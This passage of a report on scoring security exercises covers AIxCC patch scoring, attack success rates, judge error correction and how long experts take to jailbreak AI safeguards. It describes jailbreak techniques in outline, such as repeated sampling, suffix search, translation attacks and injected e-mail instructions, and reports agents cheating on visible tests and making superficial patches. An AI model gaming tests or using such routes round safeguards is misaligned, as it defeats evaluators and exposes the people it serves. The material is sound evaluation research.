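The final did show some technical advances. Six of the seven systems found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed, and the competing systems repaired 16 flaws that neither laboratory tool could. Fuzzing found 75% of the flaws in C programs but only 17% of those in Java, so a team's score on the Java projects was probably a better measure of its ability to go beyond standard methods than its score on the C projects.

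The laboratory results are only approximate. Longer fuzzing might have found more flaws, and the repair tools did not have to find their own proofs or share computers with dozens of other tasks. Many of the paper's authors belonged to Team Atlanta, which won the competition and supplied the fuzzing setup and MultiRetrieval. But they had little reason to attribute so much of the winning system's lead to stability rather than to its technology. They also sent the paper's description of the systems to all seven teams, and three confirmed it.

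Teams can also earn points without improving security when wrong patches pass automatic tests. In the expert checks, 38% of the Claude Code patches that passed every test were wrong, as were 46% of those from MultiRetrieval. Some stopped the crash without repairing its cause. For example, an agent might cut off an endless loop after a fixed number of steps instead of fixing the error that caused it. The agents need not have intended to cheat, but an automatic scorer would have credited them with repairs they had not made.

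### The rule that hid patching skill

In the AIxCC semifinal, a system could earn points for a patch only if it had also found its own proof of the vulnerability. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) describes this requirement in the originally proposed rules. Zhang and colleagues count it among the semifinal's design flaws because it disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing vulnerabilities but poor at finding them.

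Suppose system A finds 20% of flaws and can repair 90% of those it finds, while system B finds 60% and can repair 40% of those. Under the semifinal rule, A gets credit for repairing 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of all flaws and B for 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. B scores higher on repair, although A is more than twice as likely to repair a flaw once it has a proof.

For the final, DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) allowed systems to submit patches without a proof. The organisers then tested each patch against every team's proofs and their own. In the shadowsocks project, three systems repaired flaws they had never triggered. The project had five nearly identical flaws in one large function, and some systems recognised the pattern and repaired all five. The semifinal rule would have given them no points for the flaws they could not prove.

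The new rule did not completely separate the two skills, because a system still had to suspect a flaw before repairing it. The laboratory test came closer by giving both repair tools the same proofs. An organiser who wants to compare blue teams on repairs could likewise give every team the same successful attacks.

Testing patches against every team's proofs also reduced the points teams could gain from superficial repairs. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) argues that this testing rewarded teams for fixing the underlying cause instead of filtering out one input. The same method would expose an e-mail filter that blocks only one exact wording.

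A team's score depends on its rivals. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team could use its proofs to defeat other teams' patches and lower their accuracy. This strategy is legitimate and resembles what real attackers do after a repair. But the same patch could earn full points against weak rivals and none against strong ones, so patch scores from different years are not directly comparable. Organisers could make them more comparable by testing patches against the same undisclosed proofs each year and reporting those results separately.

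### Secret or published rules

The main argument for secrecy is that a team cannot easily exploit a rule it doesn't know. Vaid's experiments provide some support, though most agents cheated even without being told the rule. When the shared record already contained a cheat, 81 of 84 agents cheated if they were also told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 68 of 84 if they were not.

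Secrets are also hard to keep during an exercise. Locked Shields does not publish all its scoring details, but blue teams can study the checks in their own server logs. The organisers disguise these checks, which would otherwise arrive at exact one-minute intervals, labelled with the name of the monitoring software. At Y-12, secrecy failed because people who were supposed to be tested had access to the plans.

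Publishing the rules makes a score easier to interpret and to challenge. Participants in Locked Shields have complained about unclear scoring, and in the CAGE challenge a penalty missing from the published tables accounted for much of one defender's losses. In the AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, outsiders can see that Theori would have finished second without the accuracy penalty, and can decide whether they agree with that penalty. A team also needs to know a rule to show that the organisers misapplied it.

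It is sensible for organisers to publish the scoring rules but keep the test cases secret, because teams need to know what counts as success but not which cases they will face. DARPA released its scoring guide before the final but did not reveal the projects until play began. It also held three unscored practice rounds, audited the results, and threatened to disqualify teams that gamed the scoring algorithm. Teams that were unsure about a strategy could ask the organisers beforehand.

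For the payments exercise, the company could announce that the blue team will lose points for every unauthorised payment in the bank ledger and every genuine invoice paid late. It would keep secret which invoices are tests and when the attacks will come, then publish both afterwards. The blue team could then gain little from knowing the rule except by preventing unauthorised payments and paying genuine invoices on time.

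Organisers won't foresee every loophole, so they need the power to impose penalties that the published rules don't cover. When they use it, they should publish the original score and the reason for the change, as they should when someone overrules an umpire.

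## What an attack success rate estimates, and how judging errors distort it

Most AI red teams report an attack success rate rather than a points table like those of Locked Shields or the AI Cyber Challenge. Readers use this rate to compare systems, defences or attacks. Suppose one tester reports that 3% of attempted frauds against the payments assistant succeeded, and another reports 40%. The second tester may be better at fraud, but may also have sent 50 e-mails for each attempted fraud, included requests that nobody would call fraudulent, or used a judge that often mistakes a failed attack for a success.

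Most research on this problem concerns jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but the same arithmetic applies to stolen payments.

### The quantity behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity that an attack success rate estimates using a "probabilistic threat model" with three parts. The success criteria specify exactly which responses count as a success for the attacker. The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing. The conditions cover the attackers' access, resources and constraints.

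For the payments assistant, the estimand might again be the chance that an outsider who can only send e-mail obtains an unauthorised payment within one working day. This definition gives the success criterion and the conditions, but it still needs a distribution of goals, such as 60% fake invoices, 30% requests to change a supplier's bank details, and 10% urgent demands in a director's name. Changing any of these three parts changes the estimand. If the assistant nearly always rejects urgent demands, a test in which they make up half the goals will give a lower rate than real fraudsters would achieve.

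A test can only approximate this threat model, using a judge in place of the success criteria and a list of requests in place of the distribution of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore hold that rates can be compared only if their estimands are comparable and each rate validly measures its own estimand. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails the first requirement, and adding more patients would not help.

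Using the same procedure twice does not guarantee a valid comparison, for example if developers have trained the new model on the test requests. Tests in English and French need different requests but can still measure the same quantity.

### One attempt or the best of many

An attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed, so it depends on how the scorer combines several attempts at one goal. Suppose the red team has 20 fraud goals and ten e-mail templates, tries each template once for each goal, and obtains 12 payments spread over four of the goals.

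| Counting rule | Result |
|---|---:|
| Attempts that succeeded | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Goals achieved with the first template | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Goals achieved with the best single template | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Goals achieved with at least one template | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Goals achieved with every template | 0 of 20 (0%) |

The red team could truthfully publish any of these. The 15% is probably a little too high as a forecast, because the team chose the best template after seeing the results. The team could correct for this by trying that template on new goals.

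Best-of-*K* counting treats a goal as achieved if at least one of *K* attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts and a 98% chance in 392.

The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreaks of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Their own method left each request unchanged but varied the settings that control how the model selects words. They took eight responses from each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. The other method, GCG, searched over 500 steps for a string of characters to add to the request, but Huang and colleagues took only one response at the end. They reported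 success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG.

Chouldechova and colleagues claim only that this comparison cannot show whether GCG is better. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, using strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

They also tested how much an attacker can achieve by repetition alone. They sent 160 requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak and took 50 responses to each at a high temperature, which makes the output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, which supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Even so, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should have to show that it beats sending the unmodified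 request 50 times.

Repeating a request also produces successful attacks at ordinary settings. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2. With one response per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 responses per request at a common default temperature, the judge that gave the lowest figure found at least one success for 50% of the requests. One of the researchers read the responses and estimated the figure at about 42%, though without formal criteria.

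In another of their experiments, the ranking of two attacks reversed when both had the same limit on responses. Against Vicuna, another open model, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded for 64% of goals, and one that puts the request in a science-fiction story succeeded for 32%. But the rewriting attack could obtain up to 25 responses per goal and the story attack only one. When both could obtain at most five, the story attack succeeded for 66% of goals and the rewriting attack for 16%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could make, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

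Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the same counting problem arises with any system whose responses vary.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule and counts a goal only if every attempt succeeds. An attack that works 90% of the time would then score 35% over ten attempts. This rule suits an attacker who has only one chance and needs a dependable method, but not a fraudster who can send e-mails all day and needs only one of them to work.

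Other organisers report the share of attempts that succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked AI agents by hiding instructions in material such as e-mails, files and web pages. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all 13 models, participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. But they saw each response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634, of which 12.8% succeeded. Neither figure is comparable with a best-of-392 rate.

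The success rate also depends on what counts as success. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it in its final reply to the user. Under that rule, a stolen payment would count as a failed attack if the agent mentioned the transfer, even though the company would still have lost the money.

### What an average hides

Suppose two payments assistants are each tested on 100 kinds of fraud. Assistant A has a 1% chance of paying on any attempt, whatever the kind of fraud. Assistant B always pays for one kind and never for the other 99. With one attempt at each kind, attackers have an expected success rate of 1% against both. With 392 attempts at each, they would succeed at about 98 of the 100 kinds against A but still only one against B. Blocking that one kind of fraud would fix B, while A needs a general improvement.

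Putting the average of 1% into the best-of-*K* formula would give 98% for both assistants, which is far too high for B. Whenever goals differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average overstates the best-of-*K* rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore lets the probability vary between requests when extrapolating to more attempts.

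Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in Llama 2. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests at many settings. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, the model became less likely to comply with many requests but slightly more likely to comply with others that it had almost never answered. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-attempt rate, but the best-of-49 rate rose because even a small chance of success on each attempt adds up over 49 attempts.

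If a report gives the number of attempts and successes for each goal, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### Requests that break no rule

A test also overstates risk if it counts harmless behaviour as a successful attack. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate large AI companies' usage policies, ten for each of 16 categories. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded at the first attempt without any jailbreak. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate was 80–94%.

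The models may have been less unsafe than this suggests. One of the adult-content requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't prohibit on any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would clearly be allowed in two. Several requests asked only whether the model could help with something, such as building an AI system for political lobbying. Counting a "yes" to such a question as unsafe is a mistake, because the model has not yet helped with anything. A test of the payments assistant would make the same mistake if it asked "Can you pay a new supplier?" and counted "yes" as a theft.

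Such requests can also make a poor defence look good. If an update makes a model refuse questions about dating apps, its attack success rate will fall, although the model is no safer and has become less useful.

Comparisons between categories can also mislead, because one category may contain easier requests than another. A higher rate for adult content than for crime may reflect only how the researchers wrote the questions. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that the comparison would be meaningful if the requests in each category followed the distribution of requests from real users. The company could similarly take its test frauds from attempts its accounts department has received.

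Experts can also review requests before the test. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, two specialists rated whether each of the more technical requests was feasible, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual use, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. The specialists partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones. The researchers also sent the models these requests without a jailbreak, and the models refused almost all of them, so a high success rate in this test is unlikely to come from harmless questions.

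### How judge errors change the rate

Even with good requests and a clear counting rule, the judge can be wrong. Let α be the true success rate, the share of responses that really meet the success criteria. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The observed rate is the sum of the successes it catches and the failures it miscounts:

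observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally easy to attack. With 1,000 responses from each, the figures work out as follows:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes counted | 380 | 450 |
| Failures miscounted as successes | 80 | 150 |
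| Observed success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |

System B appears much weaker, although the same share of attacks succeeded against both systems. The judge's accuracy is 80% in both cases, so reporting it would not reveal the problem.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can reverse the calculation. Subtracting FPR from both sides of the equation leaves α × (TPR − FPR) on the right, so:

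α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B. The formula is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it assumes a judge better than random guessing, with a TPR above its FPR.

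Without the correction, a judge usually overstates low success rates and understates high ones. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it.

FAR.AI's judge makes far fewer false positives. When Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels on 600 responses, its false positive rate was 2.3% and it missed 23.6% of real successes. If 1% of attacks on a secure system succeeded, the success rate measured with these error rates would be about 3%, and three quarters of the counted successes would be false. If 60% of attacks on a weak system succeeded, the measured rate would be about 47%. The weak system's measured rate would therefore be only about 15 times the secure system's, although its true rate is 60 times as high.

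### When the correction becomes unstable

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies errors in the observed rate when TPR and FPR are close. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by 1.7 points if TPR and FPR differ by 0.6, and by ten points if they differ by 0.1.

The error rates are also estimates, which adds uncertainty. Suppose a test has *n* responses, and people have labelled *m*<sub>1</sub> real successes and *m*<sub>0</sub> real failures to check the judge. If *r* is the observed rate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

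[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*<sub>1</sub>] / (TPR − FPR)²

For system B, with 200 test responses and 100 labelled responses of each kind, this gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64% around the corrected rate of 50%. The usual interval around the uncorrected 60% is narrower, at 53% to 67%, but does not contain the true value.

When the reported success rate is low, a small error in the estimated FPR can account for all of it. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 90% reports that 3% of attacks on the payments assistant succeeded. The corrected rate is 2.2% if the FPR is 1%, and zero if it is 3%. Checking the judge on 100 failed attacks would not distinguish these cases. If it wrongly flagged two of them, its true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%. When successes are rare, having a person check every response the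 judge flags, plus a sample of the rest, usually takes less work than estimating the FPR precisely enough.

Applying a judge's error rates from one system to another is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions. For biology, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler found that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can produce a confident but wrong ranking. The study did not test attacks, but a judge could similarly be worse at recognising one assistant's refusals than another's.

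Best-of-*K* counting raises the false positive rate per goal. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed responses as successes, and its errors are independent, it will report success for 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts at each, even if every attack fails. The correction above applies to individual responses, so to correct a best-of-50 rate, the scorer needs to know how often the whole procedure of 50 attempts and judgements gives the wrong result for a goal.

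### How accurate judges are

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the responses back into English. Across three models, its measured success rate was 96.0% with a judge that looks for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model given written scoring instructions. It ranked first of eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third.

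Of 50 Vicuna responses that researchers read, 31 neither refused nor helped but only translated the request. A judge that looks only for phrases such as "I cannot help" counts these as successful attacks.

No judge was consistently the strictest. For the science-fiction attack, the classifier found no successes, while the language model put the rate at 37.3%. Judges can also disagree about which system is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave one attack a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave it 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

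Researchers compare judges with human labels because disagreement between judges does not show which one is right. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six widely used judges on two sets of labelled responses. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, performed best on both sets. On one set of 400 responses, it was 92.3% accurate, with an FPR of 5.8%. The developers of JADES created that set, which might have favoured it, but the developers of a rival judge created the other.

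Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when most attacks fail. The second set contained 330 responses, and people had labelled 73 of them as successes. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate on this set, but a judge that labelled every response a failure would have been 78% accurate. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge flagged 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its observed success rate would have been 26%, fairly close to the true 22%, because its two kinds of error partly cancelled out, which might not happen on another system.

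*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. Based on 6,642 human labels, it finds that judges do little better than chance on responses to attacks. The HarmBench classifier, which appears in both studies, was 88.3% accurate on Mu's first set, but in *A Coin Flip for Safety* its accuracy on responses to plain harmful requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another.

Most of this gap probably comes from the choice of responses. To save labelling effort, *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only for responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would get right, so the near-chance accuracy applies to difficult cases and not to everything a judge sees in a normal test. Those cases still matter because they determine how many reported successes are real. People rated only 1,437 of the flagged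 responses, about 22%, as harmful. In one comparison, correcting for such false positives moved the attack with the highest success rate, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, to last place.

The two groups also used different success criteria. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work, while FAR.AI required specific, usable guidance. The same judge could therefore be accurate by one standard and inaccurate by the other.

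Labelling too few of the responses that the judge did not flag can hide successful attacks that it missed. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 1,000 records from the payments exercise. The company's staff check all 20 and find 16 real thefts, then check 20 of the other 980 and find one more. Among the checked records, the judge caught 16 of 17 thefts, or 94%. But the one missed theft represents about 49 among the 980, so the judge probably caught only 16 of about 65 thefts overall, or 25%.

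FAR.AI's figures may have this weakness. Timm and colleagues chose 400 responses for the two models that were easiest to attack, so that the judge had flagged about half. People found that 28% of the unflagged responses were real successes. If that rate held in the full test and the judge flagged only 20% of all responses there, it would have missed more than half of the successes instead of the reported 23.6%. The researchers acknowledge that the test may have missed some jailbreaks, but argue that this does not affect the comparison between models, because the judge's error rates were similar for each.

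That argument is reasonable for the two weaker models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, for which the judge missed 24.7% and 23.0% of successes. The miss rate can't be calculated for the other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because the final human labels contained no successes against them. But because those labels covered 100 randomly chosen responses from each model, the true success rate of these attacks on each was probably below 4%, regardless of the judge's accuracy. The leaderboard's main results, however, are for newer versions of three of these four models, and the researchers had not checked the judge on those versions.

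### Checking the judge

The simplest way to reduce judging errors is to choose a success criterion that a program can check, such as a payment in the bank ledger. In the agent competition, 39 of the 41 scenarios used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In 32 of these, the attack succeeded only if a language model also scored the final reply above 7 out of 10 on criteria such as concealment. The organisers based this threshold on earlier competitions and did not test whether it was the best one for this competition.

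Where judgement is unavoidable, two people should independently score a sample of responses without seeing the automatic judge's verdict or knowing which system or attack produced each response. Someone who expects a new defence to work may score unclear responses in its favour. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether their reviewers knew which system or attack they were scoring.

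At FAR.AI, a second person labelled 20% of the sample, and Cohen's kappa between the first and second labels was 0.80. Reviewers who saw only the request and the response then relabelled all 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, and they overturned 18 of the human labels. For GPT-5.5, the first labels contained five successes, and the judge had missed all five, an apparent miss rate of 100%. The reviewers found that none of the five was a success, so the apparent misses were all human labelling errors.

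Reviewing only the disagreements can make a judge look too good, because every changed label turns a disagreement into an agreement. People and judges can also make the same mistake, and nobody rechecked the 516 responses on which they agreed. Relabelling a random sample of those responses would show how common these shared mistakes are.

Using several automatic judges does not replace human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that for some kinds of request, four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

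Appeals can catch errors that a sample misses. In the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), some attacks went to three language models, which decided by majority vote. Participants whose attacks failed could appeal to a stronger model a limited number of times each day. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *def con 33*, human judges will review contested attacks after the contest closes.

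These appeals correct only wrongly rejected successes, because attackers have no reason to report wrongly accepted ones. The appeals can therefore only raise the success rate. The organisers of the 2025 competition found some false successes by examining submissions themselves. In an exercise with a blue team, the defenders could contest successes under the same rules. If there is no blue team, the organisers should check a random sample of accepted attacks.

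Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack. A company comparing two versions of the payments assistant would publish, for each version and attack, how many responses people labelled, how many real successes the judge missed, and how many failures it counted as successes. If the new version writes longer or more apologetic replies, the old error rates may no longer apply, and the company should label a new sample before it claims the assistant has improved.

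## How to measure the effort and skill that a successful attack takes

Even with an accurate judge, a success rate means little unless readers know how hard the attackers tried. Many reports give no rate and state only whether anyone broke the system. For AI systems, someone now nearly always does. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the institute found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system it had tested.

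The effort an attacker needs to succeed for the first time is more informative than a verdict of "broken" or "not broken." If every assistant in a comparison is rated "broken," the verdicts don't help a company choose one. But AISI's experts needed ten minutes to defeat one system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat another's, a difference the company could use. A verdict of "not broken" may mean only that the red team ran out of time.

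### Rating safes by the minute

Safe testers have long rated safes by the time and tools needed to break in. Under UL 687, a standard from the American testing company UL, a safe earns the label TL-15 if it resists skilled testers with ordinary hand and power tools for 15 minutes, and TL-30 if it resists a larger set of tools for 30 minutes. Other labels cover cutting torches and explosives. Only the time testers spend working on the safe counts.

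Each label therefore specifies an attack budget and doesn't guarantee that burglars will fail. A jeweller whose alarm brings a guard within ten minutes can reasonably buy a TL-15 safe, but one whose shop is empty all weekend needs other protection besides a strong safe. Similarly, if security staff read the payments assistant's logs every evening, an attack that takes three days of visible trial and error is much less dangerous than one that takes an hour.

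The comparison with safes is limited because an attack on an AI system can be reused. Someone who finds an e-mail that fools the assistant can send it to a hundred companies that use the same product, or sell the text, whereas a burglar who has opened one safe still needs about as long to open the next. Finding a technique and using it are therefore two separate kinds of effort. Anthropic scores them separately in a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks, which it published in 2026 with its Claude Fable 5 model. On the scale's "discoverability" axis, a public technique gets the highest score and one that takes months of specialist work can get zero. Another axis measures how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack once the attacker knows it.

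Two more axes cover how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools and how many tasks it works on. Anthropic adds up the four scores to set a minimum severity level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Like the totals in Locked Shields, this sum hides useful information. A jailbreak that is hard to find but easy to use could get the same total as one that is easy to find but laborious to use, although the first becomes far more dangerous once someone posts it online.

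### Keeping the failed attackers in the data

Suppose ten attackers each spend up to 20 hours trying to get an unauthorised payment out of the assistant. One succeeds after 3 hours, two after 6 hours and one after 15. The other six fail.

The four successful attackers took 7.5 hours on average, but this understates how long the assistant resists attack because it leaves out the six who worked for 20 hours without success. Leaving them out can also make a better defence look worse. If the company improves the assistant so that only the fastest attacker still succeeds, the average falls from 7.5 hours to 3. Counting each failure as 20 hours gives an average of 15 hours, which is still too low because those six people would have needed more than 20 hours to succeed, if they had succeeded at all.

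Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They know that such a patient survived for at least five years, say, but not how much longer the patient will live. Statisticians call this observation censored, and survival analysis is the set of methods for using it. The most common one, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, updates the estimate every time someone succeeds:

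share still unsuccessful = previous share × (1 − successes / attackers still trying)

| Hours | Attackers still trying | Successes | Estimated share still unsuccessful |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 1 × 9/10 = 0.9 |
| 6 | 9 | 2 | 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7 |
| 15 | 7 | 1 | 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6 |

The estimated share of attackers who have not yet succeeded then stays at 0.6 until the exercise ends at 20 hours. The median time to success is the time at which this share falls to 0.5. The share stays above that, so the company can report only that the estimated median is more than 20 hours. Even that is uncertain with ten attackers, because a 95% confidence interval for the share who would succeed within 20 hours runs from about 17% to 69%. The true median could well be shorter than 20 hours.

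A company that wants a single figure has to assume something about the hours nobody observed. The ten attackers worked for 150 hours in total and succeeded four times, or once per 37.5 hours. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the median time to success is 37.5 × ln 2, or about 26 hours. The true median would be longer if attackers run out of ideas, or shorter if they learn how the assistant reacts. An exercise that stops at 20 hours cannot show which of these happens later.

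The method can also handle people who leave early. If one of the six unsuccessful attackers had fallen ill after 10 hours, they would count as still trying at 3 and 6 hours but not at 15, and the last estimate would be 0.7 × 5/6, or about 0.58. This assumes that people who leave would have done as well as those who stay. If attackers quit because they are stuck, that assumption is wrong and the calculation makes the system look weaker than it is. Organisers should therefore record why each person stopped.

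The time to first success also depends on the number of attackers. At one success per 37.5 person-hours, one person would need 37.5 hours on average, ten people working at once would get their first success after about 4 hours, and a hundred after about 23 minutes. "Time to first success" is therefore ambiguous unless the report states whether it means the time for a typical attacker or for the fastest of a group.

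### How long experts take to defeat AI safeguards

The best public figures on expert effort come from UK AISI's red team. Its members pose as attackers and search for a universal jailbreak that makes a model give forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would. The table combines AISI's results with press and company accounts of its 2026 tests.

| System | Type of request | Expert effort |
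|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber attacks | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Cyber attacks | "Often" within hours |

In the first test, the expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public. In the second, the team had to develop a new jailbreak, which took about 40 times as long. The report describes both systems as leading and attributes the progress to extra layers of safeguards, such as programs that monitor conversations in real time.

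The progress is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the red team's leader, puts the effort at five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not much safer, as AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack across a set of models. A company therefore can't infer how long its assistant would resist fraud from the ten-minute or seven-hour figures for biology.

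The Decoder reports that six hours of work produced a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, presumably from the same test.

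OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a less precise account of the next model. It reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. Some let the model work through long hacking tasks and appeared to leave its abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, though AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

The table doesn't show a trend from ten minutes up to seven hours and back down to six, because the requests changed from biology to hacking between the second and third rows. Each time also seems to describe a single search by one team, so it is closer to one attacker's result in the payments example than to the whole curve. A second team might have needed two hours or thirty hours.

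The testers also had help that real attackers lack. For GPT-5.6, they could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of its policy, and learn immediately whether a classifier had flagged a message. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that the testers could examine the rest one part at a time. An ordinary user who sends hundreds of suspicious requests risks losing their account. An equally skilled attacker would probably need longer than AISI did, but no published test measures how much longer.

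Expert hours also leave out the work that computers do. The New York Times describes AISI's team using its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot that had refused a request. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. An attack might take an expert ten minutes to start and a data centre a week to finish, so a useful report would give working hours, number of prompts and amount of computing separately.

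More recent company figures do not measure how long an expert would need to find a new jailbreak. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the main GPT-5.6 model. This is a large improvement on that set, but it shows only how often those requests succeed.

### What bug bounties add

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they find, so it can gather far more hours than one expert team. Before releasing its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype that protected its 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded.

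With no successes in 3,000 hours, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate at about one success per 1,000 hours (3 / 3,000). This treats every hour as equally productive, but participants averaged about 16 hours each, so the result is weak evidence about a specialist who spends 200 hours on the problem. The result also depends on counting only attacks that obtained all ten answers, so a participant who obtained nine would have failed. Anthropic later opened an updated version to the public, and an estimated 3,700 hours of attacks produced a universal jailbreak. The two versions could still be quite similar in strength, because when successes are this rare, the difference between none and one is largely luck.

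Bounty hunters may stop when the likely prize no longer justifies the work, while criminals with more to gain would continue. Organisers can only estimate how many hours people spend on an attack at home.

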